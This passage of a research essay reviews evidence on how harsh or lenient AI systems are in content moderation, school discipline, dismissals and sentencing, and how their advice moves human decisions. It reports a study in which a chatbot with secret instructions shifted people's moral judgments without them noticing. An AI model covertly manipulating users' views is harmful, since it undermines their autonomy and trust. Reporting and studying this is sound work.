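Programs built to detect harm can be both much too strict and much too lenient. Using its own list of harms, Llama Guard 4, a Meta model for detecting unsafe chatbot conversations, flagged 15% of the posts by news outlets and other organisations in the Bluesky study, all of which the annotators considered harmless. It also missed 47% of the violations among the posts that Bluesky had labelled. When given Bluesky's rules, it flagged 4% and missed 39%, which was still worse than the general-purpose model Meta had based it on.

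In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation of how this happens. They sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All five missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. The services also over-flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argued against hate, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. An average flagging rate would hide both kinds of error. A post that quotes an insult to object to it may be removed while one that hints at the same insult stays up.

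Some apparent misses come from bad labels in the benchmark. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) combines ten collections of human-labelled posts and lists examples it counts as errors by moderation programs. An earlier version of Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool both passed a post whose author distrusts female American football commentators, which is a clear failure to spot sexism. But they also passed "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child", which counts as a failure only because the benchmark labels it unsafe.

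Newer general-purpose models can struggle to apply communities' own rules. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged comments from large online communities. It identified the violation in only 40% of the comments that broke a rule, and correctly allowed 68% of the rest. The average of the two rates is 54%, barely better than the 50% that a program would score by never flagging anything. More reasoning raised the average by only one point.

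At that rate of false alarms, a model would wrongly flag more than 300 of the 1,000 posts in the earlier example and correctly flag only about eight. Results vary by community, however. *Watch Your Language* (2023) reports that the much older GPT-3.5 judged 64% of comments correctly in the median Reddit community, but 82% in the one about films.

### Letting each platform set its own strictness

Platforms want different levels of strictness. For example, X permits consensual adult content if it is labeled, while some Reddit communities restrict it. A program that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" applies the standard it learned in training, which may suit one platform but not another.

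In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with 4,000 chatbot prompts and replies that people had sorted into five levels of severity. They used a strict standard, which counted only the least severe level as safe, and a loose one, which counted the lowest three. Qwen3Guard, a moderation program from Alibaba, did best on prompts under the strict standard, but its F1 score dropped by 19.2% under the loose one, even though the researchers had adjusted its threshold for each.

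The FlexGuard model gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, and the platform chooses the cut-off for blocking. The suggested cut-offs are 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A platform would block a message with a score of 45 under the strict and moderate settings but allow it under the loose one. A platform with a small set of its own past decisions can use them to choose a cut-off instead.

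To train FlexGuard, the researchers had a stronger language model score thousands of texts using written criteria. FlexGuard then practised predicting these scores and received a reward for each attempt. One part of the reward depended on naming the right kind of harm. The other part was

2 − 4 × |predicted score − target score| / E

where E is the largest error possible for that text. If the target is 30, E is 70, so FlexGuard earns 2 for predicting 30, 0 for predicting 65 and −2 for predicting 100.

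Ding and colleagues report that FlexGuard was more accurate than existing programs and more consistent across the three standards. They tested it on chatbot conversations, so its performance on social media posts is less certain. Changing the cut-off can correct only a program's overall strictness. If a program gives a reclaimed slur a higher score than a coded threat, every cut-off low enough to flag the threat will also flag the slur.

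### The limits of pasting rules into a prompt

Putting the platform's rules in the prompt of a general-purpose model is cheaper, and the Bluesky results show that it helps. But the model may not apply the rules consistently. When Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 written criteria for each standard, its F1 score still differed by more than 8% between the standards where it did best and worst. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that changing only the structure or style of the prompt can change a model's decisions, though larger models are less sensitive to such changes.

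A model can also become stricter or more lenient when its developer updates it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often models refused to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 started refusing much more content related to Israel, with no announcement from OpenAI. Refusing to repeat a text is different from moderating a post, but a change like this could alter moderation on a platform that relies on the model, even if the platform's rules stay the same.

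Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the platform's rules are only one set of instructions the model may receive. The developer's instructions take priority over them, and users may try to slip their own instructions into a post.

Neumann and colleagues object mainly that moderation involves more than applying rules. Moderators also discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as the community changes. If volunteers stop making everyday decisions, they may lose the knowledge they need to write good rules. The community might also start wording its rules to suit the model instead of its members. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for a mistake.

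This argument describes risks but includes no experiment to show how often they occur. A platform could avoid some of them by letting a model decide first and having people hear appeals. But if most removals are wrong, as in the example with 20 violations, many authors will have good reason to appeal, and the people who hear those appeals may have little time for anything else.

### Choosing the sanction

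Two models could flag the same posts, but one could always recommend a warning and the other always a ban. They would get the same score on every test described so far.

No study seems to have compared the sanctions that language models and people choose for posts. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) comes closest, though it is about everyday breaches of social norms. Most people did nothing about these breaches, but the models predicted that people would intervene more often than they did, and recommended more confrontational responses. This suggests that models might choose heavy sanctions for posts too, but the comparison is loose because a moderator's job is to intervene, while a bystander may have good reasons not to.

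Platforms' past decisions would be a poor benchmark for sanctions, and a model that copied them would learn little about matching the sanction to the wrong. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that Twitter users who had posted hate speech were no more likely than other users to lose their accounts in one sample. In another, the difference was about five percentage points.

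According to *Predictive Response Optimization*, platforms have traditionally chosen sanctions with hand-written rules, based partly on a classifier's confidence and the author's number of strikes. But confidence is a bad guide to severity. A classifier may be certain that a mild insult is an insult but unsure whether a veiled threat is a threat, so a rule that reserves bans for confident cases could ban the person who made the insult and not the one who made the threat. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) proposes weighing a sanction's expected effects and whether it is proportionate to the severity of the violation. A toxicity score might be used to measure severity, but any bias in the score would then affect the sanction too. For example, if the score overrates reclaimed slurs, people who use them could lose their accounts as well as their posts.

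For a direct test, researchers could give models and experienced moderators the same posts and the same list of responses, from no action to a permanent ban, and compare their choices.

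## Discipline in schools and at work

Schools and employers, like platforms, can choose between milder and harsher sanctions. A principal can talk to a pupil, take away a privilege, set a detention or suspend the pupil, and a manager can warn or dismiss an employee. Very few studies compare a model's choice with that of principals or managers who saw the same case. Most of the evidence comes from experts' ratings of a model's advice, or from comparisons of its advice about pupils of different races.

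The closest comparisons from 2026 concern other parts of a manager's job. *HireWatch* (2026) gave 18 models and a few dozen human resources professionals the same hiring task and measured how often they failed to comply with US employment law. The professionals' failure rate rose from 1.2% to 11.6% under pressure from a company policy memo. Under the same pressure, nine of the models failed more often than the professionals, and six failed more than 20% of the time. A strong instruction to obey the law brought the professionals' rate back down to 1.9%. A memo demanding zero tolerance of misconduct might likewise make managers and models harsher, but the experiment did not test this.

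In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had people and models write emails as an HR officer dealing with difficult situations at work. GPT-4o judged the emails, and models passed about half of the scenarios while people passed 23.5%. The models' emails were more formal and more empathetic. But a manager can dismiss someone in a kind letter, so an email's tone is a poor measure of how severe the decision is.

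### ChatGPT's advice to principals

Kush (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT in K-12 School Discipline*, wrote ten short vignettes about pupils in trouble at school. Each had five versions that differed only in the pupil's ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian American or Native American). Kush gave them to ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. Two professors of educational administration and two high school teachers rated its advice from 1 to 5, considering how clear it was, whether it suited the pupil's age, and how well it matched the US Department of Education's 2014 guidance on school discipline.

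The average ratings for the ten vignettes ranged from 4.2 to 4.8. These are seven of them.

| Incident | ChatGPT's main advice | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to stand for the national anthem | No punishment | 4.8 |
| Wearing a T-shirt with a lyric promoting drugs | A conversation, no suspension | 4.7 |
| Frequently disrupting class | Support for good behaviour, no suspension | 4.6 |
| Spitting on a teacher, aged 8 | Behavioural assessment, meeting with parents, support | 4.5 |
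| Punching another pupil in the nose | Suspension, mediation, follow-up support | 4.4 |
| Frequent defiance | Behaviour plan, counselling | 4.3 |
| Suspected drugs in a locker | Police, suspension, a fair hearing | 4.2 |

Much of the advice was restorative, meaning that the pupil should repair the harm, for example by apologising. Suspension was among the main recommendations for only two of the ten incidents. The experts' ratings averaged 4.3 for those two and 4.6 for the other eight. The experts may have marked suspension down because the guidance favours other measures, or they may have found it harder to agree with any advice about serious incidents.

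These ratings are a poor measure of severity because they combine three qualities. Clear advice that suits the pupil's age could score well even if it is a little too harsh or too mild. Kush also did not ask the experts what they would have done themselves. ChatGPT suggested a suspension of a few days to several weeks for the punch. A pupil suspended for three weeks misses five times as many school days as one suspended for three days, and a rating of 4.4 doesn't show which length the experts had in mind.

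Kush also found small differences by ethnicity. After the punch, ChatGPT recommended "suspension" for the White pupil and "immediate suspension" for the other four, followed by identical text. For frequent defiance, it suggested outside support only for the White pupil. But for frequent disrespect, it suggested trying restorative measures before suspension for everyone except the White pupil.

Kush interprets these differences as racial bias, but they may be noise, since the study seems to have analysed only one answer per version. Asking about the White pupil several times would have shown how often "immediate" appeared by chance. The paper's text and table of results also contradict each other. The text reports differences for disrespect, but the table lists no notable ones. The table also notes more leniency for the White pupil over drugs, although the text describes the same advice for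 everyone.

### What the guidance recommends and what schools do

Advice that rates highly against federal guidance resembles what officials wanted schools to do, which can be quite different from what schools actually do. *Discipline Beyond Suspensions* (Lee, Liu and Penner, 2026) analyses records from 2022 to 2024 for a district in the American South with about 70,000 pupils. When a teacher referred a pupil to the office, administrators could choose from 47 responses, including counselling, detention and suspension.

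About 83% of referrals led to a single response, and 52% led to a single punitive response without any guidance for the pupil. Restitution and restorative discipline made up only 0.7% of all responses. Guidance of some kind made up 43%, but most of that was meetings with an administrator.

ChatGPT recommended a behaviour plan and counselling for frequent defiance. The district's least serious category of offences includes noncompliance, and the harshest response to offences in this category was in-school suspension in 31% of referrals and out-of-school suspension in 11%. If defiance belongs in that category, ChatGPT was milder than the district's administrators were in at least 42% of such cases. Its recommendation of suspension for a punch was closer to the district's practice, since nearly half of referrals in the most serious category, which includes fighting, led to out-of-school suspension.

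This comparison is rough because the district may not be typical and its administrators knew more about each pupil than a short vignette can convey. But it shows that advice can match the guidance and still be more lenient than ordinary practice.

ChatGPT's long answers make the comparison harder. It often listed six or more measures, whereas the administrators mostly recorded one. Listing another measure takes no effort, but a school has to find staff to carry it out. When a pupil received several responses, Lee and colleagues classified the referral by the most severe one. Researchers could classify a model's advice the same way. Otherwise, an answer with seven supportive measures and a suspension might seem mild, even though the pupil would still miss school.

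The district's decisions are not an ideal benchmark either, because a model that copied them closely might also copy their racial disparity. FutureEd's *Suspension Alternatives Don’t Close Racial Discipline Gaps*, a summary of the research, notes that Black pupils made up 42% of enrolment but received 74% of suspensions from school. Pupils who behave differently may deserve different sanctions, so Lee and colleagues also compared pupils involved in the same fight. Black pupils were 2.5 percentage points more likely than White pupils to be suspended from school, though this gap was only marginally significant. White pupils were more likely to lose a privilege as their harshest sanction.

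A gap that small would be very hard to find in a model's advice. The figures imply that about 44% of White pupils in these fights were suspended, compared with 46.5% of Black pupils. A researcher would need roughly 6,000 answers about each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, compared more answers than Kush did. Its researchers tested two tools that write behaviour plans for teachers, one from MagicSchool and one based on Google's Gemini. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, the prompt described a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. The researchers ran it 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with White people and 50 times with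 names they associate with Black people.

For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses, with positive reinforcement for desired behaviour. For Kareem, it recommended defining expectations clearly and teaching him other ways to behave, with no mention of positive reinforcement.

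Chalkbeat reports that the plans for pupils with Black-coded names were more punitive. None of these examples includes a sanction, though, so "less supportive" may be more accurate. A less supportive plan could still lead to sanctions later if the pupil's behaviour does not improve.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Prothero (2025, *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*) that the individual plans for pupils with Black-coded names had looked "pretty good" to him. He noticed the differences only when he compared all of these plans with all the others. Suppose a tool recommends praise in 45 of 50 plans for White pupils and 35 of 50 for Black pupils. A teacher who reads only Kareem's plan, which doesn't mention praise, can't tell that his name made the omission more likely, because five of the plans for White pupils don't mention it either.

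Fifty plans per group make a 20-point gap like this one fairly easy to detect, but are probably too few to detect one as small as the gap between Black and White pupils in the same fight.

Google and MagicSchool told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the results. Google still turned off the shortcut that teachers used to generate behaviour strategies in Google Classroom while it did more testing. The companies' failure to reproduce the results is hard to interpret without knowing which names they tried and how many plans they compared. They may also have tested a different version of the model.

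MagicSchool says it tells teachers not to enter pupils' names. Leaving names out would remove the cue that Common Sense Media varied, but other cues, such as a pupil's dialect when a teacher quotes them, could still influence the model. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI for behaviour plans at all, because a good plan draws on many sources of information gathered over a long time.

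Other research suggests that a pupil's background can influence models' advice, though not always in the same direction. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) includes an experiment from July 2024 in which a GPT model wrote plans for pupils with special educational needs. To deal with misbehaviour, the model recommended consistent routines in 60% of plans for one racial group, 30% for another and 5% for a third. But every plan included a system of positive reinforcement, the kind of support that was missing from Kareem's plan.

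*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on advice about pupils. When a pupil's description was vague but negative, the models favoured pupils from every racial group tested over the comparison pupils. A teacher's complaint about "frequent defiance" is also vague and negative, so some newer models might be more lenient with minority pupils in such cases. This would fit Törnberg's suggestion that developers may have overcorrected for bias. Low-income pupils generally fared worse than the comparison pupils, which a test that varies only race would miss.

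### Managers who consulted ChatGPT

A chatbot might also affect discipline by changing how a manager thinks about a problem. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which business students imagined managing Amazon delivery drivers. The drivers had to use a phone app that recorded speeding, hard braking and phone use. Many had started turning it off because they found it invasive and sometimes unfair, and they were already under pressure from tight deadlines.

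One group of students had to consult ChatGPT before proposing three solutions in their own words, while the other had to rely on their own reflections and experience. Those who consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely to propose solutions based on control, such as punishing drivers who turned off the app, installing cameras or encouraging drivers to report each other. The other group more often suggested listening to the drivers, negotiating with them or reconsidering their workload.

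This ratio makes it hard to tell how much difference ChatGPT made, because the share of students proposing control would double whether it rose from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The category also includes measures that aren't punishments. A camera, for example, may make a driver's job more unpleasant, but it isn't a penalty for anything the driver did. The students who proposed more control therefore did not necessarily choose heavier sanctions.

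The students who used ChatGPT proposed more control than the other group even when it suggested more humane solutions, so copying its advice does not fully explain their harshness. The researchers suggest that using the technology puts people in a detached, analytical frame of mind, whatever advice it gives.

The instructions could also explain this result. Students told to draw on their own experience may have remembered working for a demanding boss. Those using ChatGPT had to describe the problem first, and "drivers are turning off a compulsory app" makes it sound like disobedience. Researchers could test this by asking a third group to write such a description without sending it to anyone. If those students also proposed more control, the effect would come from how they framed the problem.

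Framing also matters in real disputes, because a manager who consults a chatbot usually gives only one side of the story, and models' judgments sometimes favor the person who tells it.

Some managers appear to use chatbots for decisions about people's jobs. People Matters reports a survey of 1,342 managers by the website ResumeBuilder, in which 60% had consulted a language model about layoffs and nearly one in five had let it make the final decision. The survey is weak evidence about discipline, because a company ran it and layoffs are not usually a response to misconduct. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also describes managers pasting investigation notes and draft decisions into AI tools.

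### When a dismissal is fair in English law

English law provides a benchmark for dismissal. An employee dismissed for misconduct can usually ask an employment tribunal to decide whether the dismissal was unfair, provided they had worked there long enough. The tribunal considers whether the employer acted reasonably in treating the misconduct as a sufficient reason to dismiss. This depends on all the circumstances, including the employer's size and resources, as the list of issues in the Employment Tribunal's *Mr M Hassan v London Central Transport Services Limited* shows.

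A tribunal must ask whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses open to an employer, not simply what its own members would have done. One reasonable employer might dismiss a worker for an offence while another gives a final warning, and the tribunal could accept either decision.

Under the Burchell test, the employer must also have genuinely believed that the employee was guilty and had reasonable grounds for that belief after a reasonable investigation. Unlike a prosecutor, the employer doesn't need to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

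Using a chatbot can cause problems in a dismissal case even if its advice is sensible. Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, point out that a chatbot cannot form a belief on a manager's behalf. If a manager asks one whether the allegations are true and adopts its answer, a tribunal may doubt that the manager genuinely believed them. If the manager relies on a chatbot's summary that omits important evidence, the belief may lack reasonable grounds.

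Suppose a chatbot recommends dismissing a cashier for stealing from the till. Almost any experienced manager would dismiss a thief, but the dismissal could still be unfair if the cashier's manager never personally considered whether the cashier took the money. Dismissing someone for being late for the first time would almost certainly be unreasonable, even if the manager had excellent evidence of the lateness.

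Rhodes and Hornsey advise managers to read the evidence and decide for themselves, then use AI only to help write the letter. They warn that the manager's prompts and the chatbot's answers may have to be disclosed to the tribunal. This is cautious advice from lawyers, not a ruling. Managers already rely on human investigators' summaries and can form a genuine belief from them. The risk to a genuine belief in guilt seems greatest when a manager asks the chatbot to decide what happened. It seems smaller when the manager has already decided what happened and asks which sanctions are usual, although the chatbot could still recommend one that is too harsh.

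### Scoring advice against a range

Researchers can also compare a model's advice with a range of reasonable responses. For example, they might number the possible sanctions 0 for no action, 1 for an informal talk, 2 for a written warning, 3 for a final written warning and 4 for dismissal. They might then set the reasonable range at 0 to 1 for an employee's first late arrival and 3 to 4 for stealing £50 from the till. Advice within the range scores zero, and any other advice scores its signed distance from the nearest edge of the range.

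| Invented model | Advice for lateness | Score | Advice for theft | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (dismissal) | +3 | 4 (dismissal) | 0 |
| B | 1 (informal talk) | 0 | 1 (informal talk) | −2 |
| C | 1 (informal talk) | 0 | 3 (final warning) | 0 |
| D | 1 (informal talk) | 0 | 4 (dismissal) | 0 |

Model A is much too harsh about lateness, and model B is too mild about theft. Models C and D both have perfect scores, although C would dismiss no thieves and D would dismiss all of them. The range shows whether a model's advice is defensible, but not whether the model is harsher than most managers. To find that out, researchers would have to ask managers about the same theft. If 80% of them would dismiss the thief, model C is milder than most managers, even though its advice is defensible.

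The law can help set only the upper limits of these ranges. Tribunals hear unfair dismissal claims from people who have lost their jobs, so they can rule that dismissing someone for lateness was too harsh. Nobody can bring such a claim because an employer kept a thief on, so no ruling would show that model B was too mild. Researchers would need another source for the lower limits, such as a panel of experienced managers. They would also have to describe the cases in detail, because taking £50 from the till after a warning is different from taking a sandwich that the shop was about to throw away.

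Published tribunal decisions could supply realistic cases. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair, 2026) describes the use of AI to predict UK employment tribunal outcomes as still relatively unexplored. However, many of these outcomes depend on procedure. In *Mr N Burnhope v Seaton Hospitality Limited*, for example, the employee argued that his employer had decided to dismiss him before completing a reasonable investigation. A model might predict the outcome of such a case by assessing whether the procedure was fair, with little ability to judge which offences deserve dismissal.

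### Looking for chatbots in real cases

No published tribunal decision seems to depend on a chatbot's choice of sanction. The nearest example is from South Africa, where in August 2026 an arbitrator, Menzi Fakude, allowed six former Post Office workers to pursue claims of unfair dismissal. Broughton (2026), in *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination*, reports that Fakude relied on a judgment that did not exist. The judge who reviewed Fakude's ruling concluded that the nonexistent judgment must have come from AI and declared the ruling void. But the ruling was about whether the workers could bring claims while the Post Office was legally protected from its creditors, not whether dismissal was too harsh.

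The absence of cases is only weak evidence that chatbots don't influence dismissals, because an employee may never find out that a manager used one. Lewis Silkin's *AI in the employment tribunal* (2025) warns that tribunals are likely to look unfavourably on a general question such as "Did you use ChatGPT?". A request for particular documents is more likely to succeed, but the employee would need some idea of what the manager had asked the chatbot.

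A new Californian law may make employers' use of AI easier to discover. Kobie (2026), in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, reports that the law bars employers from using AI to fire or discipline workers without human oversight. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on AI for such a decision must tell the worker in writing. A human reviewer must also support the decision with other information, such as personnel files or colleagues' reviews.

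A manager who treats a chatbot's advice as one consideration among several may not have to tell the worker about it. Human review may also miss excessive sanctions. A reviewer could confirm from the personnel file that an employee was late without asking whether the lateness justified dismissal.

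## What a machine's recommendation does to the final decision

A model that proposes ten years in prison doesn't send anyone there. A judge, principal or manager usually makes the decision, so a harsh or mild model matters only as far as its advice moves that person. A weighted average is a simple way to describe the effect:

final sentence = (1 − w) × judge's own sentence + w × model's sentence

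The weight w is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge copies it. In the earlier example, three judges would give 24, 48 and 84 months for the same assault. If they all see the model's proposal of 66 months and give it a weight of one third, their sentences become 38, 54 and 78 months. The gap between the mildest and the harshest judge shrinks from 60 months to 40. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that models vary less than judges, so shared advice could well narrow the gap between real judges too. But in the example the average sentence also rises from 52 months to almost 57, and the defendant who drew the mildest judge gets 14 extra months.

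### Dice, motions and prosecutors' demands

Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen first to pull a later judgment toward it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes the best-known experiment on anchoring in sentencing, published by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack in 2006. Experienced legal professionals rolled two dice before choosing a sentence, and their sentences moved toward the number they rolled, although it had nothing to do with the case.

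Numbers from legal procedure have the same effect. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges set compensation for a serious injury. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for falling below $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. That minimum had no bearing on the injury, but these judges awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who never saw the motion.

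A proposed sentence is meant to be relevant to the decision, which probably increases its influence. *The debiasing paradox*, a study of Chinese and American courts, reports that relevant anchors have larger effects than irrelevant ones, especially when the decision-maker considers them legitimate. Prosecutors' demands influence even experienced judges who consciously dismiss them as one side's position. A proposal from a court's own software might seem more neutral than a prosecutor's demand and could therefore influence judges more, but this is an inference from experiments with other anchors.

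The software's recommendation may itself be anchored to an irrelevant number. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* also gave the dice experiment to Jev, an AI decision model, which had to choose a sentence between three and nine months. Jev's average sentence fell between throws of 2 and 4, but generally rose with the dice from 5 upwards. Jev had answered nine trick questions correctly in all 500 runs of each, so doing well on such puzzles does not protect a model against anchoring. Through a model's recommendation, an irrelevant number in a case file could influence a judge who never noticed it.

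A model could influence even a judge who never uses one. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a study of what they call prosecutorial bias in AI legal analysis, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) report that companies now sell prosecutors tools that draft possible charges. If a draft leads a prosecutor to ask for a harsher sentence, that request becomes the judge's anchor.

### Deferring to a machine

Anchoring can affect even people who distrust the number, whereas automation bias means relying too heavily on a machine's advice and neglecting other relevant information.

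People don't always follow a machine's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. After seeing a computer program's prediction, they changed their answer in only 7% of cases. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that this was because participants knew the program was right only 68% of the time and had already given their own answer when they saw its prediction. The 7% figure may understate the program's influence, because participants who already agreed with it had no reason to change their answer.

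Given the second reason, an easy precaution would be to have judges write down their own sentence before seeing the model's recommendation. Comparing it with their final sentence would also show how far the advice moved them, so a court could calculate w for itself.

### Sentences from an AI that participants only read about

No experiment seems to have shown judges, lawyers or lay people a sentence proposed by a real language model and measured how much it changed their decisions. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) comes closest, with two online experiments in Japan. Participants acted as jurors and rated what a killer deserved on a scale from 1 (a suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). They read that an experienced judge recommended one of these and an AI trained on case law recommended the other. The researchers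 varied which of the two recommended prison and whether the killer had a sympathetic reason.

The reason for the killing mattered a great deal. A woman who strangled her husband averaged 3.43 if he had regularly beaten her, and 5.20 if she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second experiment, a man who killed his mother averaged 3.64 if she was dying of cancer and wanted to die, and 5.98 if she had pressed him to move out. Swapping the judge's and the AI's recommendations made no significant difference in either experiment.

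Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data to see whether the effect of the swap was absent or just too small to detect. In the first experiment, the effect fell within a limit set in advance for treating it as practically zero. The result of the second experiment was inconclusive.

These results show that participants gave the AI about as much weight as the judge, at least in the first experiment, but not how much weight that was. The two recommendations always conflicted, so the average would be the same whether both influenced participants strongly or neither did. Comparing a group that saw only the AI's recommendation with a group that saw none would have settled this. The researchers also excluded about half of the participants in each experiment for failing simple questions about the case.

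An earlier experiment described by Watamura and colleagues suggests that w may depend on the direction of the advice. People acting as jurors in a robbery and murder case deferred to sentencing requests from both experts and an AI, but deferred more to the experts when a heavier sentence was at stake. If this holds generally, a harsh model would influence jurors less than a harsh expert would.

### Conversations about right and wrong

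There is better evidence that real chatbots change moral judgments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) asked people whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced their answers whether or not it came with an argument. Requiring a model to give reasons may therefore do little to limit its influence.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also studied punishment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used nine-point scales to rate how immoral an act was and how much punishment it deserved. The acts included a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their view. The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if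 it was below 5.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Participants barely changed their ratings of acts they had discussed with a neutral chatbot. They found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the manipulation.

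The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and ratings that are extreme partly by chance tend to move that way anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation for the shift, but a test in which the chatbot pushed some ratings away from the middle would have been more convincing.

The effect on punishment was much weaker. There was an overall shift just after the conversation, but it had disappeared two weeks later. Arguments for leniency never significantly reduced the punishment people wanted, and arguments for strictness increased it only at the two-week mark. The effect may have been weaker because the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality rather than punishment. Still, a model that persuades someone an act is worse than they thought may not persuade them to punish it more.

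### A chatbot for 1,400 judges

Pakistan's judiciary has tested a language model with real judges. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of about 128,000 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course.

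Courts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. A district with the median share of such judges resolved about 1,848 more a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, and the judges' written opinions showed no decline in quality.

None of these outcomes shows whether sentences became longer or shorter. The appeal rate is a poor substitute, because many of the cases were civil and a defendant might not bother to appeal over an extra month. The judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, so many of them may never have asked it for a sentence. But the experiment shows that courts can randomise access to a language model on a large scale. If researchers added sentence lengths to the court records, the same design could measure the effect on severity directly.

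### What risk scores did in Virginia

The best field evidence on machine advice comes from older risk scores rather than language models. COMPAS, a commercial score, and the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. They appear to add up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. They don't read case files or write reasons, so judges may respond differently to a program that does.

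Virginia used a risk score to recommend alternatives to jail, such as probation, for low-risk offenders. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues' study of more than 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. The recommendations increased low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding jail by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. They also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

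The recommendation didn't affect all offenders equally. Judges more often rejected a recommendation of probation when the offender was Black. They denied probation to Black offenders 6% more often than to similar White offenders, and sentenced Black offenders to jail terms about a month longer. In the formula, w for lenient advice was lower when the offender was Black. A study of the program alone, even with perfectly matched vignettes, couldn't detect this disparity, because it arises when judges decide whether to follow the advice. The gap between men and women, by contrast, narrowed.

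Ho also concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation of an alternative to jail, compared with almost 26% when the judge chose jail instead. But a judge who jails someone with a low score may have noticed a danger that the score leaves out, in which case the jailed group was riskier from the start. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe another study of Virginia's scores, by Stevenson and Doleac, which simulated always following the recommendations. This led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, but slightly more reoffending. The simulation also did not account for whatever else the judges noticed, because it assumed that people in jail would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

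Stevenson and Doleac also found that the recommendations had less influence over time. If judges were gradually handing their decisions over to the machine, one would expect that influence to grow.

### Bail advice harsher than the judges

The first randomised field trial of a risk score, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, tested what happens when the advice is too severe. In 1,891 cases, judges decided whether to release defendants on their signature alone or require a small or large cash bond. They saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of these cases.

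The recommendations were harsher than the judges' own decisions, more often calling for cash bail from people who would not have reoffended. Judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but those who saw them were not significantly more likely to make this mistake than those who did not. They were also no less likely to forgo cash bail for people who would have reoffended.

The 70% figure is therefore a poor measure of influence. If a judge and a program would have agreed in 70% of cases anyway, the judge can ignore the program entirely and still match it that often, with a w of zero. Measuring the advice's effect requires a comparison with judges who never saw it.

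Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the research and conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, with little sign that judges rely on them too much. One analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of imprisonment were 0.63 times as high when the scores were used. If half of the defendants would otherwise have gone to prison, that would lower the share to 39%, a nontrivial change. But more than half of the studies were at serious risk of bias.

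Overriding a machine doesn't always improve the decision. In a study of 62 American judges, some made better bail decisions than the algorithm did, apparently by paying attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial.

### Language models that expect more crime

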